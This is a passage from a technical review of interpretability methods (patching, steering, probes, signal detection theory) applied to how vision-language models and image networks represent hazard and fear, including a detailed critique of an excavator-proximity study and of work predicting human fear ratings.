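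| Image changed: recovery one layer earlier, then at that layer | 0.086, 0.513 | 0.068, 0.526 | 0.394, 0.903 |

Part of this pattern follows from how patching works. Patching the changed word at the first layer is almost the same as changing the word in the question. The model computes its answer from the last token's vector at the final layer, so patching that vector also transfers the answer. The informative findings are that the change happens late and abruptly, and at nearly the same layer whether the word or the image differs.

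The experiment shows that these vectors can change the verdict, but not that the model must use them to reach one. It also covers only pairs a model had judged correctly, which for InternVL meant 15 of the 60 image pairs. In 46 of the image pairs, the pictures also differed outside the marked region, so the edit was less precise than intended.

Patching copies everything in the vector, including any information about whether the model will answer "Yes" or "No". To find out what information the last token's vectors held, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues projected them onto the average difference between the vectors for safe and unsafe inputs, calculated without the pair under test. For the image pairs, this projection predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.995 at the layers in the table. Its AUROC for the annotators' labels levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82. The projection therefore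 predicts the model's answer, including its mistakes, better than it predicts whether the situation is safe.

A simple control for patching is to copy in a vector from a different scene with the same label. The answer should barely change. If it changes more than that, the disruption itself may explain part of the effect. Running the patch in both directions is also useful. When the researchers copied unsafe vectors into safe runs, recovery passed 0.5 within two layers of the original point in every case.

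### Adding a direction

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a vector to the activations and lets the later layers continue:

h′ = h + λv

The vector is often the difference between the class means, and λ sets the steering strength. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues steered each pair with the average difference from all the other pairs. This changed the verdicts at about the same layers as patching the last token, so the effect doesn't depend on the individual pair. They compared their readout with random directions but don't report the same comparison for steering.

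Steering tests need control directions because a large enough push in any direction can change an answer. Laubrock compared each steering direction with 100 others. Fifty were random directions among those in which the activations vary most. The other 50 were calculated in the same way as the steering direction, but as the difference between the means of two random halves of the same class, so they carry no information about the label.

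The controls also need to push the activations by a comparable amount. Two vectors of equal length may not do this if the activations normally vary a lot along one and hardly at all along the other. Laubrock therefore ran the controls both at equal length and at an equal number of standard deviations along each direction. He also recorded how many steered states stayed within the range seen in normal runs, since a model's response to a state it would never produce is weak evidence of how it usually works.

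As with ablation, the researcher should estimate the direction on one set of scenes and test it on another, and check that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) likewise makes any causal claim depend on how selective the intervention is.

### Better discrimination or more warnings

If steering makes a model label more threatening scenes as dangerous, the model may have become better at telling threats from safe scenes, or just more likely to output "danger" regardless of the scene. The same question arises whenever researchers steer a vision-language model towards fear or intervene on its hazard answers.

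Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. A hit is a threatening scene that the model calls dangerous, and a false alarm is a safe scene that it calls dangerous. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the answers separate threats from safe scenes. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the model is to say "danger". It is positive for a cautious model and negative for one that says "danger" readily. Here is an invented example with two possible effects of steering:

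| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| After steering: more warnings | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 0.70 |
| After steering: better discrimination | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A researcher who tested only threatening scenes would see hits rise from 0.60 to 0.80 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

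Balanced accuracy separates the two cases here, but it can mislead when the model starts with a different c. A model very reluctant to report threats, with the same d′ and c = 1, would detect 33% of the threats and raise false alarms on 6% of the safe scenes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. Moving c to 0 would raise this to 0.71 without making the model any better at telling the scenes apart.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, steered language models that had to decide whether a request called for using a tool, and found that steering can change mainly the criterion. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model went from using the tool on 37% of requests to using it on 55%. Its criterion, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy dropped by 3 points. Sensitivity stayed fairly steady, partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′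 within 25% of its original value. Of the 16 models they steered, 11 shifted significantly towards using the tool, and only four passed both of the study's controls.

On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score did as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. The same control would be easy to run for threat. If adding a constant to the score for "danger" has the same effect as steering, the experiment gives no evidence that steering changed how the model assesses the scene.

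The criterion, c, also includes any preference for the word "yes". Dong and colleagues separated the two by reversing the question. For threat, the two versions could be "Is this scene dangerous?" and "Is this scene safe?", with "no" to the second counted as "danger". A preference for "yes" lowers c in the first version and raises it in the second. If c is −0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, the average, −0.2, reflects the model's readiness to report danger, and half the difference, −0.4, reflects its preference for "yes". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for "no" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution.

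These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for threats and safe scenes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors (2026)* tested this assumption on a different task, telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and found that it failed for every model tested. The paper plotted z(hits) against z(false alarms) at different cut-offs. Equal variances would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, a model that starts at 0.60 hits and 0.20 false alarms would reach about 0.73 hits when its false alarms rise to 0.40. Its d′ would fall from 1.09 to about 0.86 even though only its criterion had changed.

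The AUROC of the model's graded answer score avoids this problem. It also works when a model gives the same answer to everything, as InternVL did in the excavator study, where hits and false alarms were both 1 and z was infinite. Laubrock converts it to the same scale with

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

By this formula, d′ was 0.48 for InternVL's answer score and 1.92 for the probe on its activations. d′ can also be negative, as it often was when Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order, and changing the criterion can neither cause nor correct this.

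## A worked case: a worker near an excavator

The excavator study cited throughout this report used nearly all of these methods on one problem. Zhou considered three explanations for why vision-language models raise so many false alarms about workers near machinery. A model may fail to recognise the worker or the excavator. It may recognise both but not represent where the worker is relative to the machine. Or it may represent the position but still answer HAZARD because it has learned to associate workers and excavators with danger. These failures need different remedies, but accuracy can't distinguish them because all three produce the same wrong answer.

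### Building the pairs

The photographs came from ConstructionSite 10k, a collection of 10,013 site photographs that Chen and Zou (2025), in *Are Large Pre-trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?*, annotated for violations of four safety rules. Zhou found 723 photographs with both a worker and an excavator. In each one, software cut out one worker, erased all the workers and filled in the gaps. It then pasted the cut-out back in two places, which gave a near image and a far image with the same background. Zhou measured distance as

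d = distance between the centres of worker and excavator / √(area of the box around the excavator)

Dividing the distance by the size of the excavator makes close-up and distant photographs comparable. If the excavator's box is 400 by 250 pixels, the square root of its area is about 316. A worker 250 pixels away then has d = 0.79, and one 705 pixels away has d = 2.23. These are the median values for the near and far images.

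The software also kept the worker at roughly the same vertical position in both images. This matters because distant objects usually appear higher in a photograph, and models confuse height in the image with distance. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two objects was farther from the camera. On one benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was right 54.7% of the time when the farther object was higher in the image and 32.6% when it was lower.

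Horizontal position had no such control. The original procedure chose the farthest position available for the far image, which would often put the worker near the edge of the picture. A probe could then beat chance by detecting a worker near the edge, regardless of where the excavator stood. Zhou reports neither a control task nor a classifier trained on the worker's position alone, so it is unclear how accurate a probe using only this shortcut would be.

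Zhou checked every pair by eye for problems such as leftover workers, clipped figures and implausible placement. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed. Another 315 failed because the worker was too small to identify, so Zhou had the software paste those workers again at a larger size, and 271 of the repaired pairs passed. These subtotals add up to 351, but the paper gives the total as 355 without explaining the difference, which is too small to change the main results.

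### What the probes could read

Zhou averaged each image's activations over all tokens at a layer, then fitted a logistic regression to these averages with grouped folds. The table compares the near/far probe with the models' own answers about the same 710 images.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.824 | 0.913 |
| Answer score, AUROC | 0.681 | 0.633 |
| Probe, balanced accuracy | 0.746 | 0.831 |
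| Answers, balanced accuracy | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Pairs in which the near image had the higher answer score | 78.6% | 73.2% |

The probes that detected workers and excavators almost perfectly in Qwen used other photographs, and many of the pasted workers were small. When Zhou asked directly whether a worker was visible, Qwen answered yes for 68.7% of the near images and 54.6% of the far ones.

Whether the worker is visible therefore correlates with the near/far label. Predicting "near" whenever Qwen reports a worker would give a balanced accuracy of (0.687 + 0.454)/2, or 0.57. The probe reaches 0.746, so this yes-or-no signal can't explain the whole result, though a graded signal of visibility might explain more of it.

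The averages also included the question's tokens, so the probe might have detected the answer the model was about to give. That can't be the full explanation either, because the answer score separated near from far much less well than the probe. Zhou also chose the best layer using the same pairs, which probably inflated the AUROC by at most 0.02 or 0.03, given the number of images.

The near/far probe's score rises from Qwen's vision encoder to its language layers, which Zhou interprets as the relation becoming easier to decode. But the probe used averaged patches, so the encoder may hold more information about position than its lower score suggests.

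### Where the false alarms come from

Qwen's score favoured HAZARD for 300 of the 355 near images, but also for 263 of the far ones. It classified both images correctly in 47 pairs. Even in the quarter of far images with the greatest distances, where d ran from 3.5 to 20.6, Qwen classified 66% as hazardous. This suggests that the errors didn't arise only because some far workers were still close enough to justify a warning.

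Zhou split the answer score into parts to find out why. The score is the logarithm of the odds of HAZARD against SAFE, so a positive score means HAZARD:

score = b + Δ × r + ε

Here r is 1 for a near image and 0 for a far one. The offset b is the average score of the far images, Δ is the average increase when the worker moves near, and ε is the remaining variation. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, a ratio b/Δ of 1.1. A far image with the average score therefore has a HAZARD probability of 0.66. Moving the worker near raises the score to 1.30 and the probability to 0.79, so both images are on the HAZARD side. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, a ratio of 7.8.

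To find the source of the offset, Zhou ran the models on the same scenes with no worker at all.

| Scene | Qwen, score | Qwen, HAZARD answers | InternVL, score | InternVL, HAZARD answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker added far away | rises by 1.48 | 76% | rises by 3.26 | 100% |
| Same worker moved near | rises by 0.62 | 85% | rises by 1.03 | 100% |

Adding a worker far from the excavator changed Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker near it. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2. Zhou concludes that the presence of both a worker and an excavator affects the models more than their spatial relation does, and calls this a co-occurrence override. The description fits Qwen better than InternVL, which, when asked about danger, answered HAZARD even for scenes with an excavator and no worker.

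Qwen's results also differ on unedited photographs. Zhou collected 50 photographs of each of four kinds, and Qwen answered HAZARD for 2% of those with only a worker, 34% with only an excavator, 48% with a worker far from an excavator and 98% with a worker near one. Zhou describes this as the same behaviour, but the difference between no worker and a far worker is 14 points here, and the difference between a far and a near worker is 50 points. This reverses the order of importance found in the edited images. The comparison is weak because the four kinds show different scenes and the far workers were much farther away than in the edited pairs (a median d of 6.2), but it suggests that the ratio of 2.4 may not hold outside the edited images.

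The offset explains only part of the gap between the probe and the answers. A constant added to every score causes false alarms but can't lower the AUROC. Qwen's AUROC was only 0.681 because its scores also varied between scenes for reasons unrelated to where the worker stood. Within a pair of images of the same scene, the image with the worker near the excavator scored higher 78.6% of the time, but the worker's position was harder to detect from scores across different scenes. The probe was better at comparing images across scenes.

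### The probes on unedited photographs

The transfer test used 140 real site photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator, and half showed violations of Chen and Zou's excavator rule. Qwen itself answered HAZARD for 65 of the 70 violations and 62 of the 70 compliant scenes.

| Readout from Qwen | AUROC on the 140 photographs |
|---|---|
| Answer score | 0.557 |
| Near/far probe | 0.521 |
| General hazard probe | 0.793 |

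The near/far probe was trained on pictures of one upright, cleanly pasted worker at two positions on the same strip of ground. It evidently learned a feature of those pictures that doesn't distinguish violations from compliant scenes in ordinary photographs. The feature might be the worker's place in the frame, an editing trace that varied with position, or the distance between worker and machine, represented in a way specific to the edited images.

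The test was also harder than a plain test of distance, because the labels changed along with the images. Chen and Zou count a violation only when a worker is within the excavator's operating radius and in the operator's blind spot, and the excavator is working or has someone inside. Zhou says this rule corresponds exactly to the relation under study, but a worker beside an empty, parked excavator is near it without breaking the rule. A perfect distance probe would misclassify that scene. People also find the rule hard to apply. Civil engineering students who judged the photographs found 65.4% of the violations, and 81.0% of the violations they reported were real.

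A poor score on this test therefore doesn't prove that the probe failed to read distance. Zhou could have checked by measuring d in the 140 photographs and comparing it with the probe's readout, or by running the probe on the unedited near and far photographs from the earlier comparison, but the paper reports neither check.

The general hazard probe used the first language layer and was apparently trained on the 200 photographs of four kinds. Zhou interprets its readout as a measure of whether a picture looks like a hazardous construction scene. This is plausible because such an early layer still mostly reflects the visual input. The probe could be responding to a close-up of a machine, a busy site or an excavator that is clearly digging. These might be more common in photographs of violations, but none of them would show that a particular worker is in danger.

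Even the score of 0.793 may be too high. Chen and Zou's collection has only 70 violations of the excavator rule, and the transfer test used all of them. The 50 near photographs among the 200 were also violations of this rule, and Zhou doesn't mention excluding them from the test. If they stayed in, most of the test's positive examples were also training examples. An AUROC of 0.91 on those 50 and 0.50 on the other 20 would average to 0.793, so the published figure is compatible with no transfer to new violations.

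### Searching for the cause inside Qwen

Zhou intervened on parts of the prompt and the network to test which ones affect Qwen's answers. When Zhou blanked out the words "visible worker" in the question, the average difference in score between near and far images fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and HAZARD answers to far images rose from 88.2% to 98.6%. This run used smaller images and a longer prompt, so its starting figures differ from those above. Blanking out all the words that described the task almost removed the difference and pushed the scores much further towards HAZARD. The wording of the question therefore helped Qwen respond to the worker's position, even though it also mentioned danger.

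Zhou also removed the outputs of eight attention heads that attended differently to near and far images. This reduced the near/far difference by about 11%, while removing eight comparison heads had almost no effect. Swapping the two images' states at the last token had a far larger effect. In layer 26, it completely reversed the difference, giving the near image the lower score. But the last-token state in a late layer already contains the answer the model is about to give, so the swap does not show that the model reached that answer using the information the near/far probe reads.

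A direct test would be to remove the near/far probe's direction from the activations, check with a new probe that the information is gone, and see whether the model's answers still depend on the worker's position. Zhou used a near/far direction as one of the controls for steering but doesn't report this ablation.

Another probe separated far images that Qwen called HAZARD (false alarms) from far images that it called SAFE, with an AUROC of 0.795. If the corresponding direction caused the false alarms, steering against it should have reduced them. On 330 pairs that Zhou had not used to choose the settings, steering changed the share of far images called SAFE by only 0.003, so the direction had almost no influence on the answers.

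### A correction that uses the near/far probe

One intervention did improve on what changing the threshold could achieve. Zhou looked for a direction in the last token's state that predicted high scores for far images but was largely unrelated to the near/far readout. During a run, the near/far probe first estimated the probability that the worker was near. If the estimate was below 0.25, Zhou shifted the state along the chosen direction to lower the HAZARD score. Otherwise the model ran as usual.

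In the table, sensitivity is the share of near images called HAZARD and specificity is the share of far images called SAFE.

| Qwen, smaller images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.856 | 0.217 | 0.537 |
| Higher threshold for HAZARD | 0.775 | 0.355 | 0.565 |
| Steering on every image | 0.574 | 0.701 | 0.638 |
| Steering only where the probe indicates "far" | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.675 |

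The main result, an increase in specificity from 0.36 to 0.58, compares the gated correction with a raised threshold at the same sensitivity. This comparison is fair because any method that makes the model less likely to answer HAZARD will also clear more images in which the worker is far from the excavator. Compared with the unmodified model, the gated correction raised specificity from 0.217 to 0.575 and lowered sensitivity by about eight points. No threshold could raise balanced accuracy above 0.648, so the gated correction improved on what changing the threshold alone could achieve.

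The correction's gain came from the probe, which on its own gave a balanced accuracy of 0.746, higher than the corrected model's. Any sufficiently accurate distance detector could have worked as the gate, including a separate program that measured the gap between the two boxes, though Zhou argues that the gain shows the value of routing the model's own encoded evidence into its decision. The correction confirms that the near/far readout contains information missing from the answer score, as the AUROCs had already shown, but it doesn't show that Qwen's later layers could use that information.

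The gate would probably fail on real sites because it relies on the probe that failed on the unedited photographs. For InternVL, the correction changed no answers even on the edited pairs, because the pushes Zhou tried were too small to overcome an offset of eight.

### Do the models know more than their answers show?

Zhou concludes that both models recognise the objects and encode the spatial relation, and that the false alarms arise mainly when the models turn this information into an answer. The results for the edited pairs support much of this conclusion. In scenes held out from training, the probes separated near from far images considerably better than the models' answers did. The answers also shifted in the right direction in most pairs, so information about the worker's position reached the output. It is less certain whether the probes detected the spatial relation itself or the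 worker's position in the frame.

Other work makes underuse plausible. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which quarter of an image contained a given object. They shifted the activations at the word for the object towards the average for a different quarter. In the first eight or so layers, this barely affected the answers, although earlier research had found position information there. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the shift had its largest effect at layer 16, where it moved about 16% more answers to the new quarter than a random shift of the same size. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a shift in InternVL3-8B raised the score of the new answer by 0.42 without changing which answer scored highest. A signal can therefore affect the score without changing the answer, as in Zhou's decomposition.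 But Wang and Xu studied the position of a single object, which is simpler than the relation between a worker and a machine.

Zhou's conclusion is much less secure for real photographs. The answer score and the near/far probe were both close to chance on these, so there is no gap between them to suggest that Qwen underuses what it encodes. Qwen may encode the relation in real scenes in a form that this probe can't read, or it may fail to encode it when a scene has several workers and an awkward viewpoint. Zhou advises developers to concentrate on the decision, on the grounds that the models already have the spatial information, but in the second case better spatial training might help.

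A new near/far probe, trained and tested on unedited photographs with measured distances as labels, could help separate these possibilities. If the probe did well on new sites while Qwen's answers stayed near chance for the same labels, that would suggest Qwen underuses distance information in real scenes too. If the probe failed even with plenty of examples and a design that preserves the positions of the image patches, weak encoding would become the more likely explanation.

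## Threat and fear read from image-recognition networks

Zhou's labels recorded where a worker stood, but researchers can also use people's feelings about pictures as labels. Several groups have done this with networks trained only to recognise images, and their probes predict human ratings well, including ratings of fear. One explanation is that seeing a picture already involves much of the processing needed to find it frightening. A simpler explanation is that the probes only detect things people tend to fear. If most people fear snakes, a probe can predict their fear from any network that recognises snakes.

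### Filters that prefer unpleasant pictures

Kragel, LaBar and others published an early emotion-recognition network, EmoNet, in 2019. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a modified version of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, that sorts pictures into 20 emotion categories. Linear decoders could also tell the emotions apart using the activity in its layers, especially the deeper ones. EmoNet's creators argued that representing emotion is an intrinsic property of the visual cortex.

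Neuroscientists disagree about the origin of the emotional patterns found in early visual cortex. *The Origin of Affect-specific Neural Representations of Emotional Scenes* (Chen, Keil and Ding, 2025) describes one group of hypotheses in which the patterns arrive as feedback from regions such as the amygdala, and another in which the sensory cortex produces them itself. An object-recognition network has no amygdala, so its success shows that emotional pictures can be told apart without such feedback, but not how the patterns arise in a human brain.

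Liu and colleagues applied the idea to single filters, the pattern detectors that an image network uses across the whole picture. They ran two standard collections of emotional pictures, about 1,000 each, through VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects. The pictures were in greyscale, so the network could not use colour. For each filter, the researchers measured the difference between the average response to one class of picture (pleasant, neutral or unpleasant) and the average response to the other two, relative to the spread of responses. They dropped the 20% of filters that were least selective. Of the rest, they kept those that were selective for the same class in both collections.

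Every layer had more of these filters than chance would produce, and preferences grew stronger with depth. In a copy of VGG-16 with random weights, preferences were generally weak and showed no clear trend across layers. Training the network to recognize objects had therefore produced filters that separate pleasant from unpleasant pictures, although it was not trained to make that distinction.

To test whether these filters matter, the researchers replaced VGG-16's last layer with a new one, trained it to recognise one class of picture, and kept all the other weights fixed. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of unpleasant pictures it finds with the share of pictures it labels unpleasant that really are. Setting the filters that preferred unpleasant pictures to zero cut the score from 0.62 to 0.13 on one collection and from 0.67 to 0.41 on the other. Amplifying them raised it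 to 0.69 and 0.71. These were the largest changes in any layer, and zeroing the same number of randomly chosen filters made almost no difference.

But the new layer is a probe, so the experiment shows which filters the probe relies on, not whether VGG-16 uses the same information when it names objects. The F1 score also depends on both the layer's sensitivity and its criterion, meaning how readily it calls a picture unpleasant. About a third of the pictures in the first collection were unpleasant, so a layer that called every picture unpleasant would score about 0.50, and one that almost never did so would score near 0. Silencing filters that favour "unpleasant" may simply have made the layer use that label less often.

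The kind of object in the picture could also explain some of the preferences. Liu and colleagues found that the filters responded more strongly to the emotional class than to the object type, but they call this check preliminary because the collections contain few pictures of each type. They could not easily assess the influence of faces or living things. The "unpleasant" class also includes sad and disgusting pictures, so it is much broader than threat.

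### Ratings predicted from 180 networks

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) asked how accurate such predictions can be. They surveyed 180 networks, 160 of them trained on images without text. One set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes had average ratings of arousal (how stirring a picture is), valence (how pleasant it is) and beauty. A second set of about 500 pictures, including art, faces and landscapes, had ratings of beauty only.

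The researchers recorded the activations at every layer for every picture. Some layers have far too many activations for a regression, so they compressed these with a random projection, which multiplies each activation vector by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between pictures if the number of dimensions kept is at least

4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

where n is the number of pictures and ε is the tolerated distortion. For 900 pictures and a distortion of 0.1, this comes to 5,830. They then fitted a linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights to all pictures but one, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every picture. The score for a layer is the correlation r between predicted and actual average ratings, and each network's score comes from its best layer.

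No network can predict the noise in the ratings. To correct for this, Conwell and colleagues split the raters into random halves, measured how well the two averages agreed, and adjusted the result to the full number of raters. They call the adjusted agreement r_split and report

explained share = r² / r_split²

For arousal, r averaged 0.688 and r_split was 0.963, so the ratio of their squares is 0.473/0.927 = 0.51. The table covers the 72 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Its last column gives the mean correlation when the researchers fitted the regression to one person's ratings instead of the average ratings.

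| Rating | Reliability, r_split | Correlation with average rating | Explained share | Correlation with one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.963 | 0.688 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Valence | 0.992 | 0.663 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Beauty | 0.989 | 0.746 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Beauty, second set | 0.862 | 0.671 | 0.61 | |

On average across the four sets of ratings, the best vision-only network explained 0.729 of the explainable variance, and the best version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, explained 0.870.

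If an average rating is a true value plus independent noise, a perfect model could explain a share r_split of its variance, so dividing by the square of r_split corrects too much. Dividing by r_split instead would make little difference when r_split is close to 1, but on the second set it would lower the average network's share from 0.61 to 0.52. The two headline figures would drop to roughly 0.69 and 0.83, assuming each network did equally well on all four sets, which would still be "a majority".

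CLIP's lead could come from learning with language or from its larger training set of 400 million images, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet holds. Some of its captions probably name feelings outright, as in "a picture of a beautiful sunset". A fairer comparison uses networks of the same design trained on the same images, with or without captions. In that comparison, captions raised the explained share by 0.04 for the small network and 0.05 for the large one, but did not help the medium-sized one. Training on captions and images together did better than either alone, but the largest of these combined networks fell well short of CLIP, so the choice and number of images evidently matter a great deal.

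Every trained network also predicted better than its untrained copy, and the deepest layers usually predicted best. Among 24 networks that had the same design and were trained on the same indoor photographs for different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted best. Labels were unnecessary, though, since networks trained on ImageNet without them reached a mean correlation of 0.688, compared with 0.685 for networks trained with them. Conwell and colleagues point out that recognition could still explain this, because networks trained without labels still learn to group similar objects, and a linear probe can often read the object class from their activations.

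None of these ratings measures fear. A picture of a mutilated body would be rated unpleasant and emotionally arousing even though nothing in it could harm anyone now. The study therefore shows that activations predict two parts of a response to threat, but getting closer to fear requires other data.

### How frightening is this spider?

*SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) used 313 pictures, from close-ups of real spiders to drawings, jewellery and a few empty cobwebs. Nearly all of them show spiders, so recognising a spider is of almost no use to a probe. After exclusions, 148 people with a fear of spiders had rated the pictures from 0 to 100, with about 43 ratings for each picture.

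The researchers adapted four networks already trained on general images. In the first stage they trained only a small new output layer, which makes the result close to a probe. In the second stage they adjusted all the layers, so the network itself learned to predict fear. They split the raters into two groups of 74, trained the networks on the first group's average ratings, and tested them against the second group's averages for pictures held out of training. They chose the settings through an inner round of cross-validation.

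The best single network, a fully adjusted DINOv2, was off by 9.78 points on average. Guessing the mean rating for every picture would give an error of about 15, given the spread of the ratings. The network explained 61% of the variance, out of a possible 97% or so given how closely the raters agreed. Averaging the predictions of several trained copies reduced the error to 9.13, though Pegler and colleagues consider this figure optimistic because the copies together had seen more of the data.

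Adjusting all the layers helped only slightly. The errors of all eight combinations of network and training stage lay between 9.78 and 11.04, so even the weakest version with only its output layer trained did much better than guessing. The networks' activations already contained most of the information needed to rank spider pictures by fear before any training on fear ratings, even in DINOv2, which had learned without any labels.

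Two further checks suggest that the predictions depended on the spiders. In most pictures, heatmaps of the regions that raised the predicted fear were strongest over the spider. The researchers also generated 500 images to maximize one network's predicted fear, and an unmodified copy of that network classified 84% of them as spiders. Errors were largest for the least and most frightening pictures, which were rare in the set, and for odd cases such as a golden spider brooch.

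These results show more than that spiders are frightening, but the probe may rely on simple properties, such as whether the image contains a spider and how much of the frame it fills. The ratings also come only from people who fear spiders. They measure fear rather than threat, since a close-up of a harmless house spider can frighten such a person more than a distant venomous one.

### Thirty animals and sixty people

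People differ in what they fear, and averages hide those differences. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction between the prefrontal and visual cortices supports subjective fear*, used them to separate what a picture shows from how the viewer feels about it. In a brain scanner, 60 participants viewed 2,700 pictures of animals, 90 for each of 30 kinds, from snakes and cockroaches to rabbits and giraffes. Each picture appeared for about a second, and participants pressed a button whenever the kind of animal changed. The researchers also showed pictures of objects but left them out of the analysis.

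Everyone rated their fear of each kind of animal from 0 to 5. Thirty people reported high fear of at least one kind, and three of them had a diagnosed animal phobia. Their mean rating as a group of 30 was 1.55. The other 30 people reported no high fear of any kind, and their mean rating was 0.52.

The researchers treated each fearful person's 30 ratings as a "fear profile" and tried to predict it from brain activity in the ventral visual stream, the pathway that handles object recognition. They trained a sparse linear regression on the response to each picture in five of the six scanner runs and tested it on the sixth. Then they predicted the same profile from the brain activity of each of the 30 people who lacked those fears. If the visual areas represent the feeling of fear, the fearful person's own brain activity should predict the profile better than the other people's does.

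The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) in the fearful group, the p-value for the difference between the groups, and the Bayes factor for no difference. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if the groups are equal as if they differ.

| Region | R², fearful group | Difference between groups, p | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital cortex | 0.070 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
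| Fusiform gyrus | 0.030 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| Inferior temporal gyrus | 0.010 | 0.95 | 5.1 |
| Middle temporal gyrus | 0.006 | 0.13 | 1.7 |

Decoding did not differ reliably between the groups in any region. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues conclude that the visual areas may represent neutral features that go with fear ratings, such as scales or shells, without representing the fear. Their data fit this view but don't establish it. The only Bayes factor above 3 comes from a region with hardly anything to decode. In the occipital cortex, where decoding worked best, the data only mildly favour equality between the groups. The difference in the occipital cortex became somewhat larger, though still not significant, when the researchers compared each fearful person only with people whose ratings didn't correlate with that person's profile.

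The groups did differ in how visual areas related to the rest of the brain. The researchers measured how closely the fear readout from a visual region matched the readout from another region across pictures. After correction for multiple tests, five of 27 pairs of regions showed a closer match in the fearful group. These pairs linked visual areas to parts of the prefrontal cortex and to the insula, a region often associated with bodily feeling. The match with the amygdala did not differ reliably between groups. The closer matches are the study's main positive evidence about felt fear, but they are correlational, and closer attention to feared animals might produce the same pattern. For three of the five pairs, the comparison included only 22 of the 30 fearful participants, apparently because some regressions failed to converge.

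### Why shuffled fears are almost as easy to predict

The same study ran all 2,700 pictures through CLIP and VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and fitted probes to predict the 30 fear profiles. Probes on nearly every VGG19 layer predicted the profiles above chance, as did probes on the 512 numbers CLIP computes to summarise an image. The researchers see this as further support for their view, since neither network learned to identify threat or fear.

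The researchers also ran a control task of the kind described earlier, which helps show how much of this success has to do with fear. They shuffled each profile at random among the animals, so that a person's rating for spiders might go to sheep, and fitted new probes, with one arbitrary label for each animal type. They don't state the average R² values for CLIP, but they plot the values for both real and shuffled profiles on an axis from 0.50 to 0.70. This implies that CLIP predicted even the shuffled profiles with an R² above 0.5. It predicted the real profiles significantly better (p = 0.000001), by at most 0.2 if all the values lie on the axis.

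A fear profile contains one rating for each kind of animal, so all 90 pictures of cockroaches have the same label. The folds followed the scanner runs, which mixed the animals, so a probe could meet each kind in training and again in the test. Suppose that for each animal k there is a linear readout aₖ(h) that is close to 1 for pictures of that animal and close to 0 for all others. Then

predicted fear = r₁a₁(h) + r₂a₂(h) + … + r₃₀a₃₀(h)

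where r₁ to r₃₀ are the person's ratings. A weighted sum of linear readouts is itself a linear readout, so a single linear probe can do this. Shuffling the profile only changes the values of r. With perfect animal readouts, the probe would predict every profile perfectly, whether it belonged to a spider phobic or came out of a hat.

Real profiles can still have an advantage over shuffled ones because the readouts are imperfect and people tend to give similar fear ratings to animals that look alike. Suppose the probe can't tell worms from caterpillars and outputs the average of their ratings for both. If a person rates both at 4, the output is still correct. If shuffling gives one of them a 4 and the other a 0, the probe outputs 2 and is wrong by 2 points on every picture of either. The advantage over shuffled profiles therefore shows that animals with similar CLIP activations tend to get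 similar fear ratings. This is evidence that fear ratings are related to appearance, but it is a far more modest finding than the raw R² suggests.

For VGG19, the reported significance test compared the scores with zero. Recognising animals is enough to score above zero, so the result is weak evidence that the network carries information about fear beyond what it needs to recognise animals.

The researchers also generated images designed to produce a high fear readout from CLIP. The images contained features of the animals that the person feared most, such as a bee or a caterpillar. The researchers did not find the images frightening, but judged this by eye and ran no formal test. One would expect such images from a probe that adds up animal detectors.

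A stricter test would hold out all 90 pictures of one animal, as the earlier example did with falling loads, and predict the person's fear of that animal from the pictures of the other 29 animals. Even if this worked, the prediction would be about kinds of animal rather than situations, because the pictures were tightly cropped, with no other objects clearly visible, and a snarling dog had the same label as a sleeping one.

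### Does perception carry fear or only predict it?

Conwell and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from networks than Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues do. They argue that a network has no body and no thoughts, so perception alone could support whatever it predicts about human feeling. Since networks predict most of the explainable variance, perception may play a larger part in feeling than it has in many psychological theories. The two groups disagree about what a probe's success implies about people, though neither thinks the networks feel anything.

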